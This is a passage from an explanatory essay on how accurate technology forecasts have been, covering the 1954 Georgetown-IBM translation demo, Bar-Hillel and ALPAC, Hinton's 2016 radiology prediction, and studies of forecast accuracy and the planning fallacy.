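A "no earlier than" forecast is also easier to get right than a deadline, because it fails only if the event comes early. Brooks's 2021 date was still valuable because it was only slightly before the event, and he gave it when GM was telling investors to expect much more by 2019.

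## Machine translation in 1954 and radiology in 2016

In 1954, researchers expected useful machine translation within about five years, but it took roughly half a century. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. AI has since acquired much of that skill, but hospitals need more radiologists than before.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

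On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. One translation was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert of Georgetown University had organised the project with IBM to show that machine translation was feasible (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

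The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, along with number codes that determined which rule applied. It translated the word *ugla* like this:

1. It split the word into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*.
2. The stem's code triggered a rule that checked the ending. The ending *-a* selected "angle", while *-ya* would have selected "coal".
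3. The ending's own code made the program print "of" in front of the noun, giving "of angle".

The rules depended only on neighbouring words. The 60 or so sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Most were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". About 20 covered other subjects and impressed the journalists more, but Georgetown's linguist had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. The program did produce the translations itself, but its builders had chosen the sentences and written the rules for them, so a perfect score did not show how well it would translate new ones.

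Dostert told reporters that "five, perhaps three, years hence", machine translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". One newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract research funding. A large grant arrived in 1956, and within months Georgetown's researchers had abandoned the coding method used in the demonstration.

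### "The box was in the pen"

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation himself, but came to think that translation without human help was "just a dream" for the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asks the reader to imagine a boy called John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The argument runs as follows:

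1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two.
2. Readers choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen.
3. Neither grammar nor a dictionary contains that fact. Nearby words don't settle the matter either, since "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words.
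4. A translation program would therefore need knowledge of the world as well as of language.

Colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge. Bar-Hillel called the idea "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

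Bar-Hillel also warned against mistaking early progress for most of the work. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, counting every combination of word meanings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible meanings, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but if it guesses the last four words at random, it has only a 1 in 81 chance of getting the whole sentence right. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, much as handling rare situations later did for driverless cars.

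### The ALPAC report and the loss of funding

In October 1963 the US agencies that funded translation research asked for an independent review. The resulting committee, ALPAC, first met in April 1964 and included two former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

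Georgetown's group tried to produce useful translations in 1962, but people had to edit the output. The edited translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translations. In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Readers of edited machine translations were 11% slower, and their comprehension was 13% lower.

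ALPAC printed samples from four systems that had translated the same article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The committee also printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were much easier to read. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that it was unfair to compare the 1954 program with later systems, because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its makers had prepared for. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the technology had got worse. The 1954 demonstration had misled people because it was limited to those prepared sentences.

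According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for about 20 years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. But its effect is easy to exaggerate. Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. ALPAC had only called rapid success very unlikely, and it was right. It also quoted Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was convinced, correctly, that fully automatic translation would become practical "some day", though he gave no date.

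### When useful translation arrived

The method that eventually worked did not depend on linguists writing rules. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM revived a statistical approach. To translate a Russian sentence r, a program of this kind looks for the English sentence e that maximises:

P(e) × P(r | e)

The first term is the probability of e as a piece of English, which the program estimates from a large collection of English text. The second is the probability of r as the Russian version of e, which it estimates from documents that people have translated. Google launched a free online service based on this approach in 2006 and began switching it to neural networks in 2016. Neural networks use the whole sentence, and today's large language models can use a whole document.

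Language models now translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world and that it wouldn't arrive soon, but wrong to say that no "imaginable program" could get the sentence right, because models learn a great deal of knowledge from text without anyone having to list the facts. Bar-Hillel (1962) also made a stronger forecast, that even for scientific texts the quality of unaided machine translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators.

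| Entry | Dostert | Bar-Hillel, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Georgetown professor seeking research funds | Academic critic |
| Exact words | "may well be an accomplished fact" | "will never approach" qualified translators |
| Date | 7 January 1954 | 1962 |
| Deadline | January 1957 to January 1959 | None |
| Resolution criterion | People can use unedited translations of technical text in several languages | Refuted if unedited translations of technical text come close to professional quality |
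| Reason offered | The demonstration had proved the idea feasible | Research had reached an impasse |
| Verdict at the deadline | Not met | No deadline |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Met late, between 2006 and 2016 | Refuted for widely used languages |

Useful machine translation arrived 47 to 57 years later than Dostert forecast, depending on how good a translation has to be to count as useful. Bar-Hillel could reply that he was describing an impasse that only a radical change of approach would end, and that such a change came.

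People still check machine translations when a mistake could do serious harm, as in contracts, court evidence and instructions for taking medicine. In 2024, US regulators began requiring health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical text. Checking also matters more for languages with little text to train models on.

Errors have become rarer but harder to notice. Two of ALPAC's four systems printed "onion/bow" when they could not resolve which meaning was right, and the other two left many words in Russian. The results were tiresome to read, but they showed which words the program had not resolved. A modern model usually picks one meaning and writes a smooth sentence around it. Bar-Hillel had warned that specialised dictionaries carried this danger. A biology dictionary that always translates the Russian word *kletka*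 as "cell" would fix the "cages of different fabrics", but it would be wrong when a paper mentioned an actual cage. If the result still made sense, an editor might have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016

Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, spoke at a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists in five years. He added that "it might be ten years", according to Data Skeptic. His reason was that a program could get much more experience than a person, in the slightly paraphrased version given in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*

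Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction about diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from Hinton's advice about training, which depended on many things outside it.

| Entry | AI will read scans better | Hospitals can stop training radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | AI researcher who also worked at Google | Same |
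| Exact words | "going to do better than radiologists" | "People should stop training radiologists now" |
| Date | Autumn 2016 | Same |
| Deadline | Late 2021, or late 2026 with the longer allowance | Same |
| Resolution criterion | AI alone reads most common types of scan more accurately than most radiologists | Hospitals need few or no new radiologists |
| Reason offered | Programs can learn from more scans than a person can | Follows from the first claim |
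| Verdict at the deadline | Not met in 2021; partly met in 2026 | Not met at either date |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Partly met | Not met |

### Accuracy in trials

Some of the best evidence that AI helps comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program rated each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans rated 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, as described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

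Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The trial shows that screening with AI is not meaningfully worse by this measure, but it doesn't firmly establish that it is better. It also can't show how the AI would perform alone, because a radiologist read every scan.

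*RADAR*, a study published in Science in September 2026, compared an AI model directly with radiologists. The model was trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them. It looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the body, whereas most earlier tools looked for only one finding. On scans from 300 patients, it performed better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than the model.

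This is close to what Hinton predicted, but it covers only one type of scan and came almost ten years after he spoke. In tests on nearly 40,000 real examinations, the model's average AUC was 0.913, which means it gives a patient with a condition a higher score than a patient without it about 91% of the time.

A model that looks for 146 findings can have a good average score and still raise many false alarms that someone has to rule out. Suppose it raises a false alarm for each finding in only 1% of healthy patients, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy patient is then 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁶, or about 77%.

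### Approved products and the demand for radiologists

By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,451 medical devices that use AI, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs. The total had reached 1,614 by September 2026. These counts don't show how many hospitals use the products or how much work they save. Gans, drawing on an essay by Deena Mousa, notes that most radiology models answer a single question about a single type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

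The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. In 2025, average pay rose 9% to $571,000, and American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology.

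AI may have saved some work despite these figures, since the shortage might have been worse without it. An ageing population and wider health insurance have increased the demand for scans. Reading scans is also only part of the job. Gans estimates that diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time, and that much of the rest goes to supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching.

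In the *RADAR* study, AI assistance cut reading time by 30.7%. If reading takes a third of the working day, that saves about 10% of a radiologist's time, and an 11% rise in demand would cancel the saving. Even if AI did all the reading, a 50% rise in demand for the other work would keep the same number of radiologists busy.

Payment rules and uncertainty about responsibility also protect radiologists' jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that a program missed. Private insurers worry that one faulty model could harm many patients at once. Even at the same average error rate, a model's mistakes are more likely than those of a group of radiologists to lead to many similar claims.

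Gans argues that radiology's survival should make people more confident that AI won't displace other workers, since radiologists seemed especially exposed. The comparison is weaker for jobs that lack radiologists' legal protection. For example, a company can publish a machine translation of its website without asking a translator to sign it.

### Hinton's correction, and what his advice would have cost

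In May 2025, Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis (*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, 2025). According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he said on another occasion that he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years would move the date to about 2031.

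The trials support much of this correction, and in Sweden the AI took over most of the second readings. But Hinton's 2016 advice was about the whole profession, so limiting his prediction to image analysis doesn't make that advice right.

Following the advice would have worsened the existing shortage of radiologists. An American doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended around 2021. About 1,000 qualify each year, so the country would now have some 5,000 fewer.

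Training fewer radiologists would leave fewer people able to check the AI. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Hospitals that rely on AI to read scans therefore still have to teach new doctors to read them.

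## Systematic studies of how accurate technology forecasts are

People remember Dostert's, Hinton's and Musk's forecasts largely because they failed, so these cases can't show how often technology forecasts fail. Several research groups have collected many forecasts and scored each collection by a single rule. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%, partly because the rules differ so much.

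### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers had compiled by searching publications dating back to 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala mainly compared how far ahead people had placed them. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34% were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found little support for the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

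AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the comparison of experts with non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The database had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

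| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build human-level AI seem to have expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, though the groups are small. The table doesn't show who was right.

### Several hundred forecasts, scored by date

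In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues scored the accuracy of about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 would count as successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

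*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The rule is more lenient than a strict deadline. It allows about seven extra months for Altman's forecast of much less hallucination within two years, so that forecast succeeds despite coming true two months late. Brin's five-year forecast fails even with the 18 extra months the rule allows.

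Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion. Experts were best at naming things that would eventually happen, but numerical methods predicted the timing better. The same team later checked a larger set of 1,055 forecasts, and numerical trends again did best, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

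In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same rule to 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37% of the time. Across all subjects, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the 16% figure is weak evidence about experts in general.

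Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. That doesn't follow for expert opinion, which succeeded less than 21% of the time. The statistical test was only for whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being better than guessing.

Both studies also found that forecast dates were too late about as often as they were too early. Forecasters could still be too optimistic overall, because Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. Suppose that out of ten predicted events, three happen earlier than forecast, three happen later and four never happen. The measurable errors are balanced, but seven of the ten forecasts were too optimistic.

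### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti reported much better results. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

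The scoring rule helps explain the high average. A technology counted if any country had a tested prototype by 2020, a company offered it for sale, or anyone was using it experimentally. By that standard, a 2012 forecast of driverless cars by 2017 would probably have come true in 2015, when one of Google's cars carried a blind passenger through Austin. The rule measures whether something can be done at all, which is closer to capability than to reliability.

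The study also didn't penalise forecasters for technologies they failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti consider a more serious limitation. Both worked for the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-term forecasts are useful.

Computing also did best in an older set of forecasts. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list, but only about 45% came true, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel rated the same list and judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication right, compared with half or fewer in other fields.

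Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and growing capabilities were already steady trends in 1967. Hallucination has no comparably long record, partly because companies such as OpenAI have kept changing which tests they report results for.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have run late. People picture the steps of their plan and overlook the many ways it could go wrong.

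In a well-known example, Kahneman was working with a team on a school textbook, and its members estimated that they would need about two more years. Kahneman asked one of them, a curriculum expert who had made the same estimate, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

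In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even their estimates assuming everything went badly averaged 49 days. Armstrong and Sotala cite this research to support the claim that managers who aren't directly involved in a project often estimate it well.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, found the same pattern in public works. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nine out of ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

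### Applying past delays to a new forecast

Flyvbjerg turned an idea of Kahneman and Tversky's into a practical method called reference-class forecasting. A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes are used to judge a new forecast. A simple version has three steps:

1. Choose the past cases.
2. Divide the time each one took by the time its forecaster had allowed, and find the median of these ratios.
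3. Multiply the time allowed in the new forecast by that median.

Suppose that in December 2026 a company promises an agent that will complete 99% of restaurant bookings within 24 months. One possible reference class is the driverless-car forecasts by Tesla's rivals:

| Forecast | Months allowed | Months taken so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google | 60 | 96 (met) | 1.6 |
| Nissan | 88 | 160 (not met) | more than 1.8 |
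| Ford | 64 | 124 (not met) | more than 1.9 |
| Zimmer, Lyft | 60 | 123 (not met) | more than 2.0 |
| Urmson, Google | 54 | 141 (not met) | more than 2.6 |
| General Motors | 25 | 109 (not met) | more than 4.3 |

The median is at least 2, so the booking agent should take at least 48 months and arrive in December 2030 or later. Leaving out the unfulfilled forecasts would be a mistake, because only Brin's would remain and the ratio would fall to 1.6.

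The result is different for industry forecasts about chatbots' errors. The ratio is 0.9 for Gates on mathematics, 1.1 for Altman's improvement and 1.2 for Suleyman, using the lenient limit that Marcus reported. It is already above 1.8 for Gates on invented details and above 2.6 for Habib. At the median ratio of 1.2, the booking agent would be about 29 months away, in spring 2029.

Flyvbjerg's method doesn't specify which class to use. A booking agent resembles a chatbot because it runs on a language model, but it also resembles a driverless car because it acts before anyone can check it. Both classes consist of forecasts that people remembered, whereas the method works best with a complete record of similar projects. The example shows how to do the calculation, but its dates are rough.

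A cautious planner would use a higher ratio than the median. To be 80% sure of a date, the planner would need a ratio that 80% of past cases stayed within. That ratio can't be calculated yet for either class, because too many of the forecasts in each are still unfulfilled.

### When forecasters expected too little

The best evidence against general pessimism comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. That is one to three times as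 long as promised, a range that includes the median for chatbots.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
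| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd found that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

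None of these questions concerned hallucination, calibration or whether a model gives the same answer twice. The closest was about the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, but an agent that fails one task in five is far from dependable. Under Ord's model in which the risk of failure falls during a task, an AI that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time would complete one-minute tasks about 99% of the time. Todd's results are therefore strong evidence that people underestimated AI's capability, but little evidence of how well they forecast its reliability.

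Todd was also scoring some of his own forecasts, and other checks found more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. For Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers, who had given dates for 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. But according to Planned Obsolescence, most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

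Todd says his own forecasts were too low partly because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If the ratio of successes to failures doubles every six months, a model that starts at 2% will score 4%, 8% and 14% over the next 18 months, so anyone who expects two more points each time will be far too pessimistic. The same mistake may also explain why reliability forecasts tend to be too high.

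Near the top of the scale, the same rate of progress can make forecasts too high. If a score rises from 57% to 72%, someone who expects another 15 points each time will predict a perfect score within a year. The score will actually reach 91% after a year and take three years to rise from 72% to above 99%. Steady progress can therefore lead people to underestimate future capability and overestimate future reliability.

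### Why developers' dates tend to be early

Developers have a financial incentive to give early dates, since promising dependable AI can attract customers and investors. But the planning fallacy also affects people with nothing to sell, such as Buehler's students. Flyvbjerg argued that honest error could not explain the overruns in public works, because planners' estimates had not improved in 70 years despite many chances to learn from their mistakes. Musk also kept setting early dates after missing previous ones, which could be a deliberate strategy or the optimism of someone who always thinks the last problem is nearly solved.

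The best way to tell whether incentives or sincere belief led companies to give early dates would be to compare their public dates with their internal ones. Incentives would be the likelier explanation if the internal dates were later, but if they were equally early, the developers probably believed what they said. Lawsuits sometimes reveal documents containing such internal dates.

Developers may also be optimistic because they see unreleased models and early results, which would explain why company leaders did better than superforecasters in Todd's comparison. But anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look well informed when progress is rapid. To distinguish better information from constant optimism, researchers would need to check whether developers can predict which abilities will improve quickly, or also score their forecasts over a slower period.

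In *Futurist predictions*, Luu writes that some of the better predictors knew their field deeply. Luu found that Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft foresaw the future of technology with "uncanny accuracy", but gave dates too vague to score. Fye and colleagues similarly found that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Habib, likewise, understood part of the calibration problem in 2024 but wrongly expected a solution within a year.

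Selection could produce the same pattern even if nobody changed their mind to suit an employer. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Armstrong's regrouped figures are consistent with this, since the researchers working on human-level AI gave the earliest dates. Researchers could survey people before they join AI companies and again some years later to see whether the field attracts optimists or makes people optimistic.

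Journalists add further selection bias when they choose whom to quote. Collections that keep every forecast avoid this problem. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them, although it does the grading itself. Its *Predictions* reports that two of its ten forecasts from 2025 came true, five partly did and three failed. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reports that 53% of 59 earlier forecasts came true. Nobody seems to have made a similar collection of developers' forecasts about reliability, but selective quotation can hardly explain Musk's long run of missed deadlines.

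Vague wording makes predicting an early date less risky for the speaker. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. That forecast can't be scored without knowing what "reliable" means.

Asking forecasters for a number can show how much of their optimism is in the wording, as the 20% that Marcus attributed to Suleyman did. The State of AI Report includes a number in a forecast for 2027 that is still open. It predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model.
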